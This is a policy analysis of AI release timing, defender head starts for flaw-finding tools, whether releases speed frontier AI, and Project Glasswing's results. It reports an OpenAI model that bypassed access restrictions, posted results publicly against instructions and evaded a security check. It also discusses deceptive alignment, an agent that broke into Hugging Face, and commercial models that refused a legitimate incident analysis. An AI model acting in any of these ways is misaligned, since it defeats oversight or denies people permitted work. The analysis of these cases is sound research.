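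Ordinary cyberattacks fit these assumptions fairly well. A break-in at one hospital is serious but limited, and other hospitals can fix the same flaw before a larger attack. The assumptions fit less well when thousands of organisations run identical software, because the first successful attack could then reach all of them. Releasing a tool that finds software flaws to everyone at once would also give defenders no head start.

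The argument that early release lets society learn from small accidents applies poorly to engineered pandemics. A pathogen that spreads by itself can do the same damage however few people use the tool that helped make it, so limiting a trial to 1 percent of users doesn't limit the harm to 1 percent. Near misses, such as a blocked order for dangerous DNA, can give some warning. But Altman already warns of AI-assisted pathogens and calls for defences that work against any pathogen, and governments can build those without waiting for an accident.

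Accidents are also a poor way to learn about war between great powers or the seizure of a state. These events are rare, and their early signs, such as better propaganda or surveillance, may look little like the final crisis.

Loss of control is the hardest case to judge because small versions of it have already happened. OpenAI's *Safety and alignment in an era of long-horizon models* (2026) describes a model, in limited use inside the company, that was designed to work alone for long periods. The model got around restrictions on its access to the outside world and posted results publicly, although it was instructed to share them only internally. In another case, it worked around a security check while trying to recover other systems' private solutions. OpenAI's existing tests had missed this behaviour. The company suspended access and used the failures to write new tests. It also trained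 the model to keep following instructions during long sessions and added a monitor that reviews the whole sequence of actions and can pause the work. When OpenAI replayed a small set of the earlier situations, the new safeguards caught considerably more of the unwanted actions, and the company judged the ones they missed to be minor. It then restored limited access.

OpenAI presents this as support for iterative deployment. It is good evidence that real use reveals problems that tests miss, and that a warning can change a developer's practice. But it is weak evidence for releasing systems to everyone, because OpenAI learned all this from use by its own staff, whose access was easy to suspend. The replay also covered only kinds of failure that OpenAI already knew about. Even this small accident was partly irreversible, because other people had seen the method and used it in their own work,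 although OpenAI quickly closed the public posting. The method was a harmless way to train a small language model faster, but a dangerous one would have been just as hard to take back.

The model in this incident openly described its workaround in its comments to the user. A more dangerous system might behave well until it had enough power to resist correction, which researchers call deceptive alignment. Years without incident would then provide little reassurance. Suppose there is a 20 percent chance that a system is harmful. If a year of wide use would expose a harmful system 90 percent of the time, a year without incident lowers that chance to about 2 percent. If deception cuts the rate of exposure to 10 percent, a year without incident lowers the chance that the system is harmful only to about 18 percent.

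Narayanan and Kapoor consider catastrophic misalignment speculative and deception an engineering problem. They argue that organisations won't trust a system with important decisions until it has proved reliable in less important ones. That caution protects against systems that are clumsy or take instructions too literally, but a deceptive system would pass those early trials. Their stronger reply is that developers can examine a model's internal workings, and that better AI also makes deception easier to detect. Developers can do most of that work before the public has access, so learning about this danger is closer to Gans's lab learning than to learning from use.

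## The case for giving defenders the tool first

For a dual-use tool such as the flaw-finder, who gets it first can matter as much as when it is released. Supporters of a head start would therefore release it early, but only to defenders at first.

### The deployment problem

Holden Karnofsky, who writes about AI strategy, describes a "deployment problem" facing a developer on the verge of building extremely powerful AI. Rushing to use the AI might cause a global catastrophe, but waiting too long might let someone less careful deploy a dangerous system first. Karnofsky compares this to racing through a minefield where a single mine could kill all the racers.

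He wants developers to share information selectively. They would publish methods for making AI safer, show some evidence of dangerous capabilities only to people they trust, and keep a model's weights secret. Weights are the numbers that training produces, and anyone who copies them has the model. He also argues for defensive deployment, which means releasing a system only when it is unlikely to cause a catastrophe, but then doing so urgently. If safe AI has already helped people close most security holes, a dangerous AI of similar ability will have fewer to exploit.

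In a longer analysis, Karnofsky imagines a company that has between six months and two years before anyone else is likely to deploy comparable AI. He argues that until the company can trust its own systems, it should work on alignment, guard its weights and make deals with rivals that reduce the pressure to hurry. Once it can trust its systems, waiting is itself dangerous, and the company should use them to reduce the risk from other developers.

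Karnofsky is mainly concerned with AI that has dangerous aims of its own, and he hopes safe systems will be widely used. But a tool that finds flaws can be dangerous even if it follows instructions perfectly, because it also follows a criminal's instructions. Giving it to defenders first puts it to defensive use quickly while limiting who has access.

### How long the head start has to be

If a head start works, vetted maintainers get the tool, find a flaw, and write and test a repair. Users then install the repair before attackers get a tool that could have found the same flaw. Defenders are safe in time if

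time to find and repair + time for the repair to spread < head start

The head start ends when attackers get an equivalent tool from any source, even if the developer still hasn't released its own.

Suppose defenders get the tool four months before attackers. The makers of a web browser need one month to find and repair a serious flaw, and automatic updates deliver the repair to all users over the next month. The maker of a hospital device needs three months because it has to test the repair more carefully, and hospitals install the repair at an even pace over the following ten months. Attackers can exploit the flaw as soon as they have the tool. The table measures exposure in months, weighted by the share of users who are unprotected, so two months with half of users unprotected count as one.

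| | Browser | Hospital device |
|---|---|---|
| Everyone protected after | 2 months | 13 months |
| Exposure if everyone gets the tool at once | 1.5 months | 8 months |
| Exposure with a four-month head start | none | about 4 months |
| Same, if attackers learn the flaw from the repair | 0.5 months | 5 months |

A four-month head start is enough to protect every browser user but only a tenth of the hospitals. The hospitals still gain more from it, because their exposure falls by about four months, compared with one and a half for browser users. A head start can be well worth having even if it is too short for full protection.

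The last row allows for attackers who compare the old and new versions of a program to see what the repair changed. *The Oracle's Gambit* (Landolt, Lorenz and colleagues, 2026) reports that turning a repair into an attack used to take days or weeks and now takes hours. Once attackers can do this, giving the hospital device's maker more than three months doesn't reduce exposure to that flaw any further. To reduce it further, hospitals would have to install the repair faster.

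Landolt and colleagues also model an AI company that chooses how many weeks defenders will have a new model before attackers do. Defenders benefit from having a better model than attackers, but hardly at all when both sides' models improve. When both sides move from GPT-4o, an older OpenAI model, to Anthropic's Claude Mythos Preview, attacks rise by about a quarter and defenders' losses barely change. Giving Mythos Preview to defenders 24 weeks early, the best choice in their main case, cuts attacks by about a fifth compared with releasing it to everyone at the same time.

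The case for some head start is more secure than the figure of 24 weeks. Five experts, all simulated by one language model, estimated how much each AI model helps attackers and defenders. When Landolt and colleagues varied those estimates, a head start was still the best policy in 80 to 95 percent of runs. But they assumed the size of the loss from delay, and the company in their model decides exactly when attackers catch up, because nobody can steal the tool or build an equivalent before then.

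Commey (2026), in *Who Does Withholding Delay?*, drops that last assumption. In this model, the chance that a selected defender is protected in time is

μ / (μ + λ) × (1 − exp(−(μ + λ) × τ))

Here μ is the yearly rate at which selected defenders finish putting protection in place, λ is the yearly rate at which capable attackers get a substitute for the tool, and τ is the number of years until public release. In Commey's illustrative starting case, defenders take about five months on average and attackers about a year. A four-month head start gives defenders about a 50 percent chance of finishing in time, and the chance rises only to 72 percent if the developer never releases the tool publicly. If defenders instead need two years on average and attackers three months, a one-year head start gives defenders an 11 percent chance, and a longer one adds almost nothing.

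Attackers may soon get a substitute for the defenders' tool. *Uplifted Attackers, Human Defenders* (2025) notes that AI companies have commercial reasons to improve their models' coding, and that the same skills help people find and exploit software flaws. A rival company's ordinary coding agent could therefore end the defenders' head start, even if no one intended it to.

Withholding a tool can also delay defenders more than attackers. Suppose a hostile state's hackers need six months on average to get a substitute, and a water utility needs two years. After one year, Commey's formula gives the hackers a 14 percent chance of still lacking one and the utility a 61 percent chance. If those were the only two users, releasing the tool to everyone then would mostly help the utility. But it would also help small-time criminals, who may have no other way to get one.

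Commey compared four policies under 2,048 combinations of assumptions. A head start followed by public release of the weights was best in 31 percent of them. Releasing the weights immediately, with safeguards that skilled users can remove, was best in 44 percent. These shares depend heavily on the range of assumptions and aren't the odds that either policy is right. But they show that the argument for a head start needs evidence about how fast each group would otherwise get the capability.

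### Which tools should spread

*Superintelligence Strategy* (Hendrycks, Schmidt and Wang, 2025) proposes that dual-use technology should spread widely and without restrictions if it favours defenders, but not if it favours attackers and could cause a catastrophe.

They think attackers have the advantage in both biology and critical infrastructure. Developing a cure takes longer than releasing a new pathogen. Infrastructure software can go unpatched for years or decades because a plant can't stop running or the software's maker has gone out of business. Software that updates often, such as the Chrome browser, is more resilient.

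The rule is hard to apply to a flaw-finder, because the same tool may favour defenders of browsers but attackers of water plants. *The Impact of AI on the Cyber Offense-Defense Balance* (2025) lists 44 ways its authors expect AI to affect cyber conflict and finds no single answer to which side AI will help. The balance can also change over time, because a flaw-finder is less useful to attackers once maintainers have repaired old flaws. A head start lets maintainers make those repairs before the wider release.

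A head start of a few months wouldn't give defenders the same protection against a tool that designs pathogens, because people can't protect themselves from a new disease by installing a patch. Such a tool would need lasting restrictions. Barnett and Scher expect that if governments regulate AI only lightly, developers will probably release highly capable models openly, which would make those restrictions very hard to maintain.

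### Designs for restricted access

Policy researchers call the general approach differential access. IAPS's *Policy Actions for Enabling Cyber Defense Through Differential Access*, from the Institute for AI Policy and Strategy, describes it as promoting adoption among cyber defenders while limiting access to the riskiest capabilities. Developers can do this in several ways:

| Design | What defenders get | What everyone else gets | Main weakness |
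|---|---|---|---|
| Vetted partners | The full tool, for selected organisations | Nothing until wider release | Few defenders have direct access |
| Tiered access | More capability for users who pass stricter checks | A basic version with safeguards | Checks are slow, and attackers may pass them |
| Full and restricted versions | The full tool, for a few | A version that won't build attacks | Users may get around the restrictions |
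| Testing service | A report on their own weaknesses | Nothing | The operator can test only so many systems |

A developer can give defenders a tool first by limiting it to vetted partners, as Project Glasswing does. In a tiered scheme, an operating-system maker might get the tool with few safeguards, while an independent researcher could use it to prove that a flaw is exploitable but not to plan an attack on a named target. Hendrycks and colleagues favour a similar approach in biology, based on identity checks. A virologist who passed the checks could use capabilities unavailable to a new anonymous account, and the developer could withdraw access after misuse. A government agency might also keep the most dangerous tool to itself and offer a testing service, in which it attacks a hospital's network with permission and tells the hospital what to fix.

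None of these designs is enough without people to make the repairs. *Making AI Work for Cyber Defenders*, from the Washington think tank CSIS, says trusted access has to come with fast decisions about which flaws to fix first and an effective repair process. IAPS's *Advancing America's Cyber Strategy with Differential Access* recommends that the US government secure access for federal agencies, contractors and operators of critical infrastructure. It also recommends standards and automated systems to help them use that access to protect themselves.

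Developers also have to decide when to end the restrictions. LRQA's *The Defender's Window* (2026), from a company with its own threat-intelligence team, claims that Glasswing and OpenAI's Trusted Access for Cyber have opened a window of 12 to 18 months for defenders. Commey would instead tie a head start to results, such as tested repairs and coverage of important open-source software. He would review it if a new foreign model appeared or defenders failed to deliver the promised repairs. Tying it to results is better than setting a fixed date alone, but a company that profits from exclusive access could use unfinished repairs as an excuse to keep it, so an outside review should also have a deadline.

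### Who is left out, and who decides

The organisations that most need help often do not get early access. Developments Today's *Defensive AI is advancing, but access is uneven* reports that roughly 40 technology firms and institutions initially had access to Mythos Preview, while most governments and central banks did not. Cost may exclude others. CNAS's *Tipping the Scales* (2025) lists the growing cost of running the most capable models as one reason AI may come to favour attackers. A volunteer who maintains an open-source library may need computing time and paid help as well as access to the model.

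Supporters can reply that developers should start with suppliers whose repairs protect many others. When the maker of an operating system fixes a flaw, a clinic in another country benefits without using the tool. This is a good reason to start with a small group, but those repairs don't help a tax office that runs software written only for itself. Commey notes that more maintainers cover programs, languages and countries that one central team would miss. Widening access in stages would therefore protect more people than keeping the original group.

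However, wider access makes leaks more likely. If each recipient has a 1 percent chance of leaking the tool during the head start, independently of the others, the chance of at least one leak is 33 percent with 40 recipients and 98 percent with 400. The harm depends on what leaks. A developer that runs the tool on its own servers can shut down a stolen account, but it can't recall stolen weights. Hosted access is therefore much safer for a large group.

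Early access also gives its holders power over others. A company could secure its own products months before a smaller rival, and a government could use the same tool to break into other countries' networks. Logging use and limiting the tool to software that the recipient maintains would make abuse harder, at least when the tool runs on the developer's servers. These safeguards would be much less effective against a government that could force the developer to make an exception. A short head start makes this advantage temporary, but permanently restricting the most dangerous tools would make it last, so those tools need stronger outside supervision.

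The company that owns the tool usually decides who counts as a defender, and it has interests of its own. Commey points out that controlled access protects subscription revenue and control over customers whether or not it makes anyone safer. The company can also get the decision wrong. In July 2026 an autonomous AI agent broke into Hugging Face, a platform for sharing AI models. The security team tried to analyse the attack with commercial models, but the models refused because the evidence contained real attack commands. The team finished the analysis with GLM 5.2, a model it could run on its own machines.

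Commey suggests that critical organisations keep a vetted model of their own for such emergencies, or that providers offer identified responders an emergency mode with detailed logs and later review. Governments could also set the criteria for access and hear appeals. That would make decisions about access more accountable at home, but a US agency would still have reason to put American hospitals ahead of foreign ones.

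## Does releasing applications speed up more dangerous AI?

The case for delaying a video generator depends on its release bringing dangerous AI closer. In the earlier break-even calculation, a modestly protective tool was still worth releasing if it brought dangerous AI forward by less than about five weeks. Whether a typical release brings it forward by hours, weeks or months therefore matters a great deal.

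A released application can speed up frontier AI development by earning money that buys computing power, exciting investors and rivals, drawing skilled people into frontier work, or doing AI research itself. Nobody has measured any of these effects all the way from a product launch to a more capable model, so the evidence mostly covers individual steps.

### Revenue that buys computing power

When customers pay for a product, its developer can rent more chips, run more experiments and train a larger model, which attracts more customers. Cunningham, Althoff and colleagues (2026), in *The Economics of Recursive Self-Improvement*, model this loop along with several others. They describe each step by its elasticity, the percentage change in one thing when another rises by 1 percent, and multiply these elasticities together, so one weak step weakens the whole loop.

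Axios reported in September 2026 that OpenAI's annual recurring revenue was near $70 billion, and Reuters reported in August that Anthropic's annualised revenue had passed $65 billion. Both reports rely on unnamed sources, and both figures extrapolate recent sales to a full year. But Cunningham and colleagues note that outside investment funds most of the laboratories' spending, so the link between sales and chip purchases is weaker than these figures suggest.

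Epoch AI estimates that the computing power used to train frontier models grew about 4.2-fold a year after 2018. By one estimate that Cunningham and colleagues use, better algorithms also cut the computing power needed for a given result to about a third each year. Assuming both trends continue, a product that increased the computing power used for training by 1 percent would, by a rough calculation, bring each level of capability forward by about a day and a half.

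Suppose a companion chatbot earns a tenth of its developer's revenue, and revenue pays for a third of the developer's spending. If the money is spread proportionally across everything the company does, the chatbot raises the company's training compute by about 3 percent and brings its next models forward by about five days. The effect would be larger if the sales attracted more investment. The chatbot would have little direct effect on the frontier if the company were far behind it.

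The effect of extra revenue also depends on whether laboratories can use it to get more chips. According to Epoch AI, the top laboratories don't use most of the world's AI computing power, and rapid growth in revenue and funding has let OpenAI and Anthropic expand their computing power faster than the world total has grown. So for now, they can use their customers' money to move chips from other uses to frontier AI. Within a few years, the top laboratories may hold a much larger share, and their growth would then depend more directly on how many chips the world makes. One laboratory's extra revenue might then mostly let it outbid another for chips.

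Serving customers uses chips that could otherwise train new models. Epoch AI's *The Epoch Brief* (2026) reports that demand for tokens, the small pieces of text that models process, appears to be growing much faster than supply. A popular product could slow training this year by using those chips, and speed it up later because its revenue can pay for more.

### Excitement that draws in investors and rivals

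A successful product can also influence what people build even if they never use it. Epoch AI's *Hyperscaler capex has quadrupled since GPT-4's release* finds that capital spending by the largest data-centre companies has grown 70 percent a year since the model's release in March 2023, reaching nearly half a trillion dollars in 2025. If the trend continued, Alphabet, Amazon, Meta, Microsoft and Oracle would spend $770 billion in 2026, although company statements and analysts' projections point to somewhat slower growth. S&P Global (2026) reports that these five companies' share of all capital spending in the S&P 500 rose from 13 percent in 2020 to 30 percent in 2025, and that analysts expect it to reach 52 percent by 2028.

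These figures are more reliable than the revenue reports because they come from company filings, public plans and named forecasters. But they include warehouses and other things unrelated to AI. The research firm CreditSights estimates that about 75 percent of the 2026 spending would fund AI infrastructure, according to Silicon Canals. For the four largest companies, that would be about $540 billion of the planned $720 billion.

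Because companies compete, a release can increase AI spending by much more than the money it earns. Alphabet's chief executive, Sundar Pichai, explained his company's plans by saying that "the risk of underinvesting is dramatically greater than the risk of overinvesting". If every competitor thinks this way, one company's successful product can raise spending at all of them.

Excitement can also provoke resistance. Cunningham and colleagues report that local opposition led to the cancellation of at least 20 American data-centre projects in the first three months of 2026, and that projects worth $85 billion have been cancelled over the last three years. That $85 billion is about an eighth of what the four largest companies plan to spend in 2026 alone, so resistance has offset only a small part of the boom.

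None of this shows how much of the spending any product caused. Investors may be responding to what the best models can do, which they would have learned eventually even without a consumer launch. Another product probably also has less effect now than in 2022, because a new companion chatbot is unlikely to change Alphabet's views.

The nearest thing to a natural experiment is a study by Gupta, Qian and colleagues (2026), *Generative AI and Entrepreneurship*, which uses the release of ChatGPT to examine American startups whose work was more exposed to generative AI. These startups grew faster and moved through financing rounds more quickly. Venture capital shifted towards smaller, more frequent investments, and more new firms appeared. This is good evidence that a release can redirect investment, but small deals don't pay for frontier training. According to *Do AI Activity Indices Really Measure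 AI Activity?* (2026), very large deals made up about 73 percent of the value of global AI investment.

### ChatGPT as a test case

OpenAI released ChatGPT on 30 November 2022. Semafor's *Two years ago, ChatGPT triggered an AI boom* (2024) credits it with setting off a wave of investment and pushing AI into politics, and reports that 35 percent of the startups funded by venture capital in 2024 were AI-related. ChatGPT is a useful case because developers could already use models of broadly similar ability, and much of what changed was that anyone could now talk to one for free through a convenient chat interface.

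Part of the improvement came from reinforcement learning from human feedback (RLHF), in which people rate a model's answers and training makes highly rated kinds of answer more likely. Paul Christiano worked on developing RLHF at OpenAI from 2017 to 2020 as a step towards aligning AI with human intentions. Critics later argued that it had mainly made chatbots easier to sell.

Christiano answered them in 2023 with what he called a wild guess that his work on RLHF and early language models had probably sped up AI progress by a few tenths of a percent during those years, and may have brought powerful AI forward by a few days. He thought other people would have developed RLHF once it mattered commercially, and that simpler training on examples of good conversations would have worked nearly as well at the time.

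Christiano guessed that the ChatGPT release itself sped up AI development by one to four weeks, while a critic in the same discussion guessed 8 to 16 weeks. They nearly agreed that ChatGPT might have added about $10 billion to AI investment, out of a total that the critic put at $200 billion to $500 billion. The critic thought this money went more directly towards artificial general intelligence than most AI spending did, and worried that the launch had started a race between Google and Microsoft. Christiano thought the public had underestimated existing models and would have realized this by the time GPT-4 appeared.

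GPT-4 came out three and a half months after ChatGPT. If OpenAI had skipped ChatGPT but still released GPT-4 in March 2023, investors would have seen an impressive system by then. Three and a half months is therefore a reasonable upper limit on how long skipping ChatGPT would have delayed more dangerous AI, unless an early start compounds. The true delay is probably much shorter, because OpenAI and Google already had the money and staff to keep working at nearly full speed. It would be near the upper limit only if progress depended mainly on newcomers, who couldn't start hiring and building until investors were excited.

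The steady long-run growth in computing power doesn't show whether ChatGPT's release sped up AI development. The 4.2-fold yearly growth that Epoch AI reports began years before the release, which suggests that ChatGPT didn't create the trend. But keeping up that pace takes far more money every year, and excitement about ChatGPT may have kept that money coming, so growth might have slowed without it.

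If a year of preparation lowers total risk by one percentage point, losing the one to four weeks Christiano estimated would have added about 0.02 to 0.08 points of risk, and losing the critic's 8 to 16 weeks would have added about 0.15 to 0.3 points. The net increase may be smaller, because ChatGPT also alerted governments earlier and because, Christiano argued, holding back useful systems leaves more room for spending to jump later.

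Few products have an effect as large as ChatGPT's. If a new video generator had a hundredth of that effect, it would bring dangerous AI forward by two hours to a little over a day. An effect that small would rarely outweigh the benefits of a tool that clearly protects people.

### People drawn in or away

Forethought points out that a new application can slow AI progress by pulling talented people away from other areas of AI. For example, an engineer who leaves a frontier laboratory to build a treaty-verification system slows that laboratory slightly. But a new application could also speed up AI progress, since a student who joins a chatbot company may later move to a frontier laboratory.

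Cunningham and colleagues cite estimates that the laboratories' total staff doubled or tripled each year from 2023 to 2025, and that researchers' salaries made up about a third of the cost of developing frontier models. People are therefore a large input, as well as chips. But we can't tell from these numbers how many researchers a product attracted, since higher pay and better models would attract them too.

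Suppose 50 of 10,000 frontier researchers spend a year building a negotiation assistant instead. If labour accounts for a third of research effort and algorithms improve in proportion to effort, the lost work delays the frontier by about six hours. Adding 50 new recruits to frontier research would speed it up by about as much. A small protective project therefore has almost no effect on the pace of frontier AI in either direction.

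Larger effects could come from investment that pays for hiring across the industry. *Do AI Activity Indices Really Measure AI Activity?* finds that countries with more venture capital in one year scored higher on an AI hiring index the next year. This link appears only after adjusting for differences between countries and years, and it does not appear in a comparison of industries. Hiring also rose about eighteen months after ChatGPT's release, but part of that rise was a return to its level before 2021.

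ChatGPT also pushed some people away from AI. In the study by Gupta and colleagues, the more exposed startups cut jobs within two quarters, mainly junior and implementation roles. Workers who lost those jobs tended to move to lower-paid work that was less exposed to AI.

### Tools that do AI research

Applications differ most clearly in whether they themselves help to build better AI. Forethought calls automated negotiation tools peripheral to core AI progress, because they could affect its pace only through hype and talent. Other applications have spillovers, where success in one area speeds up work in another. For instance, a system that automates biology research might provide methods for automating AI research.

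For tools with spillovers, Forethought would weigh earlier benefits against lost preparation, as in the break-even arithmetic. The answer can change over time, because going without a helpful application becomes a bigger loss as AI applications account for more of what happens in the world.

AI companies already report large effects from their own tools. In the system card for Claude Mythos Preview, which describes the model and its tests, Anthropic's staff estimated that Claude made them about four times as productive. Anthropic also reports that its engineers each merged about eight times as much code per day in the second quarter of 2026 as in 2024. In Anthropic's tests, Mythos Preview made better AI research decisions than human researchers 64 percent of the time, up from 50 percent for the company's 2025 models. OpenAI said in July 2026 that the share of its research computing power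 used for internal AI coding had grown 100-fold in six months. *Measuring AI R&D Automation* (Chan, Padarath and colleagues, 2026) cites Alphabet's figure that AI generates half of Google's new code.

These numbers mostly measure activity or opinion, and more code doesn't always mean more finished work. MIT Sloan's *AI boosts worker productivity — but does that translate to final outputs?* (2026) reports that Demirer, Musolff and Yang found AI raised coding activity by up to 180 percent but software releases by only 30 percent, with no matching rise in downloads. Chan and colleagues say that benchmarks mainly test software engineering, and that there is little evidence on other parts of research, such as choosing which ideas to pursue.

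### Can the research loop sustain itself?

Cunningham and colleagues ask whether AI's help with research could become a self-sustaining acceleration, in which AI progress keeps getting faster even if the number of researchers and chips stops growing. In their model, this happens if

return to research × response of research effort to AI capability × response of capability to better algorithms > 1

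The return to research is about 1, because research effort and algorithmic efficiency have both roughly tripled each year. The last term is about 6.5 when capability is measured on the Epoch Capabilities Index, which combines many benchmarks into one score. The acceleration would therefore sustain itself if each extra point on the index raised research effort by more than about 15 percent.

The best available estimate is below the threshold. Claude Opus 4.8, a 2026 model, scores 16 points above Claude 3.7 Sonnet from February 2025. If researchers became four times as productive over those 16 points, each point raised their productivity by about 9 percent. They would have needed to become nearly twelve times as productive to reach the threshold. Cunningham and colleagues think even the fourfold figure is very likely too high because it comes from the staff's own impressions.

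A loop that falls short of this threshold can still speed up progress a great deal. In the same model, 9 percent per point would eventually more than double the rate of algorithmic progress for a given growth in researchers and experiments. If the true gain in productivity was twofold, the increase would be about 40 percent. Research tools could therefore speed up more dangerous AI by far more than any other application does, without causing an intelligence explosion.

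Several things could limit the loop. AI may write experiments faster than a company can find chips to run them. Data may run short, and the easiest improvements may come first. If two necessary steps in training each use half the computing power, cutting one step's use to zero only halves the total, and further progress depends on the other step. AI may also improve quickly at tasks with clear scores but slowly at others. But Cunningham and colleagues think each point of capability is becoming more valuable for research, so the loop could cross the threshold soon.

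Withholding a research tool from the public doesn't prevent most of the acceleration, because a developer can still use its own coding agent to build its next model. Public release adds revenue and gives rivals the same help, which matters most for rivals whose own tools are much worse. A company that keeps its agent private but uses it for frontier research avoids only these added effects, and the public loses all the agent's benefits.

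### Which applications cost the most

The ranking below compares applications built on existing models. The sizes are guesses for one prominent release of each type, based on the calculations above.

| Rank | Application | Main way it speeds up the frontier | Likely acceleration |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | Automated AI researcher | Does the research itself | Weeks to months |
| 2 | General coding agent | Speeds up research; brings in revenue | Days to weeks |
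| 3 | General assistant that reveals a new ability | Excites investors and rivals | Days to weeks |
| 4 | Companion chatbot or video generator | Brings in revenue, but occupies chips | Hours to days |
| 5 | Flaw-finder | Brings in revenue; shares some methods with coding agents | Hours to days |
| 6 | Drug-discovery model | Attracts some investment and talent | Hours or less |
| 7 | Negotiation assistant, treaty verifier or pathogen monitor | Attracts a little attention | Close to zero, in either direction |

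The order of the applications in the table is more reliable than the effect sizes. An automated AI researcher directly improves AI, while a pathogen monitor would do so only through several weak steps. The order in the middle of the table is much less certain.

Automated safety research is among the applications that could speed up dangerous AI the most, because the same skills can advance AI capabilities. But it may also offer far more protection than the other applications in that group. The risk of acceleration is a reason to direct this research carefully, for instance by reserving computing power for safety work, but it isn't enough reason to hold the research back.

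All of this causal evidence is weak. The estimates for ChatGPT are guesses about a single event, one of them from a person defending his own work. The spending figures show what happened after certain releases, not what would have happened without them, and the study with the best causal design is about startups. Better data could narrow the range considerably. Chan and colleagues want companies to track how they divide computing power and whether automation helps safety research as much as capabilities research. Cunningham and colleagues ask for credible estimates of how a laboratory's cost of raising money changes when its models improve, which would help replace guesses about investors' excitement with a measurement.

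## Did a head start help defenders? Software security in 2026

Project Glasswing is the closest thing yet to a real trial of giving defenders a head start. On 7 April 2026 Anthropic announced that it would not make its new model, Claude Mythos Preview, generally available. Instead, it gave the model to the project's twelve launch partners, which included Anthropic itself, Apple, Google, Microsoft, JPMorganChase and the Linux Foundation. According to *Does Frontier AI Strengthen Cyber Defense?* (Mosk, 2026), the partners could use it for defensive work on their own and open-source software, and Anthropic committed up to $100 million in usage credits. More than 40 other organisations, which Anthropic didn't name, also got access. Many partners had already been using the model for several weeks, so the head start began in March.

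Government tests suggest the lead was large. The UK AI Security Institute found that Mythos Preview solved 73 percent of its expert-level hacking exercises, which no model could solve a year earlier. On ExploitBench, which measures whether a model can turn software flaws into working attacks, it scored 57.2, compared with 40.7 for OpenAI's GPT-5.5 and 38.1 for Claude Opus 4.8, Anthropic's best public model at the time.

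### From suspected flaw to repair

Anthropic's *Project Glasswing* (2026), an update of 22 May, reported that the company and about 50 partners had found more than 10,000 flaws of high or critical severity. Anthropic did not say how many of these the partners had repaired in total. It also reported that Mythos Preview had flagged 23,019 possible flaws of all severities in the company's own search of over 1,000 open-source projects.

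| Stage, as of 22 May | Flaws rated high or critical | Share |
|---|---|---|
| Flagged by the model | 6,202 | 27% of all 23,019 flagged |
| Checked by people | 1,752 | 28% of the 6,202 |
| Real | 1,587 | 91% of those checked |
| Real, and confirmed as high or critical | 1,094 | 62% of those checked |
| Reported to maintainers | 530 | Includes some that nobody had checked |
| Patched | 75 | 14% of those reported |

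Anthropic gave three reasons for the low number of patches. Most reports were still within the 90 days that maintainers usually get before details become public. Some maintainers fix flaws without announcing it, so the count was probably too low. Maintainers were also so overloaded that some asked Anthropic to slow down. Severe flaws found by the model took an average of two weeks to patch.

Companies fixed flaws in their own code faster than open-source projects did. Customers of Claude Security, a scanning product that Anthropic sells to businesses, patched more than 2,100 flaws in three weeks using Claude Opus 4.7, a model that anyone could buy. The main obstacle in open source was therefore a shortage of volunteers to check and repair code, which better tools for finding flaws don't solve.

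In *Anthropic's Project Glasswing Update* (2026), the security expert Bruce Schneier calls the project a fantastic PR move, finds "something fishy" in the data, and objects that Anthropic withholds the details and asks the public to trust it. Anthropic has a good reason to keep unrepaired flaws secret, since publishing them would help attackers. But each partner could have reported, without exposing anyone, how many flaws it had confirmed and how many it had fixed, as Mozilla did when it reported fixing 271 flaws in one version of its Firefox browser.

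Schneier also denies that Mythos Preview finds flaws better than other models do. The government tests don't settle this, because they mostly measure how well models attack, not how well they find flaws. Mozilla's experience suggests he is wrong, since it found over ten times as many flaws with Mythos Preview as it had with Claude Opus 4.6 in an earlier version. But Mozilla may also have searched harder the second time.

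Outsiders could partly check Anthropic's open-source findings once it began publishing a ledger of them. Garrity (2026), in *The Anthropic Glasswing Receipts Are Starting to Trickle In*, reviewed the ledger in September for VulnCheck, which sells data on software flaws. He counted 202 flaws marked as fixed, while Anthropic's dashboard listed 421. Among the flaws that both Claude and the maintainers had rated, Claude rated 91.5 percent high or critical, while the maintainers rated only 51.3 percent that way. The May update's count of severe flaws may therefore be much too high, although the paid reviewers had been less strict than the maintainers.

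The gap between finding and fixing vulnerabilities then grew. VulnCheck's *After 7-months, Glasswing Overwelms Maintainers with Underwhelming Findings* (2026) reports that Anthropic had 37,966 findings by 2 November. Of these, 7,349 were public and 217 were marked fixed, which is 3 percent of the public findings and 0.6 percent of the total. More than 1,600 were duplicates. The maintainers of curl, a widely used tool for transferring data, rejected 19 of 34 published reports as not being vulnerabilities.

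The figure of 217 is almost certainly too low. VulnCheck itself traced 442 publicly recorded flaws to Anthropic, and such records usually appear with a fix. But even if the true number of fixes were several times higher, most of the findings would still be unfixed.

The partners' own results remain harder to judge. Anthropic said in October that its partners had found at least 129,000 verified flaws between April and July, more than 33,000 of them of critical or high severity. Todd (2026), in *Anthropic Widens Access to Bug-Hunting AI. Remediating Is Still the Hard Part*, notes that these figures come from a survey of some partners, and that fewer than half of those surveyed disclosed how many flaws they had patched.

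### Firms with access and firms without

Mosk, an economist at Queen Mary University of London, uses the public register in which each disclosed flaw gets a standard identifier, known as a CVE, rather than Anthropic's numbers. He compares 13 Glasswing firms (the launch partners and IBM, which joined in May) with 267 Chinese firms. Anthropic's terms had barred Chinese-controlled companies since September 2025, so none of them could gain access partway through. He measures how much more the Glasswing firms changed than the Chinese firms between October 2025 and September 2026, so lasting differences between the groups don't affect the result.

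Disclosures at the Glasswing firms rose by about 120 percent relative to the Chinese firms, or about 36 more a month per firm, from an average of 29. Disclosures of high-impact flaws rose most, by about 150 percent. Disclosures of flaws in how software checks permissions or passwords also rose. No automatic test can confirm these flaws, so the model was finding more than just the easy ones.

These look like new discoveries. The median time between registering a flaw and publishing it fell from 75 days to 22, which wouldn't happen if firms were clearing out old reports. Flaws credited to the firms' own staff rose from about 4 a month per firm to 32. But reports from outsiders, none of whom had Mythos Preview, also roughly tripled, so some of the rise must have other causes, such as better public models or more attention to these firms' products.

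The comparison group is the study's weakest point. The Chinese firms are much smaller, they disclose flaws under state rules, and they had none of Anthropic's models, not just no Mythos Preview. Claude Opus 4.6 came out in February 2026, and when Mosk allows for a separate jump from that month, the increase he attributes to Mythos Preview falls from 120 percent to about 63 percent. The lower figure may be too low, because the effect attributed to Opus includes March, when partners were already trying Mythos Preview.

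Mosk also ran several checks that support the main result. He finds no effect when he pretends the launch happened a year earlier, no clear divergence between the two groups before March, and no sign that China tightened its disclosure rules in 2026. The result also holds when he leaves out any single Glasswing firm.

He then compares the Glasswing firms with 26 large companies outside China, such as Oracle, Intel and Adobe. Relative to them, the increase is only about 40 percent, and the evidence for it is weaker. Part of the reason is that this comparison stops in May, before Anthropic gave about 150 more organisations access. The increase relative to the Chinese firms was also modest in the first two months.

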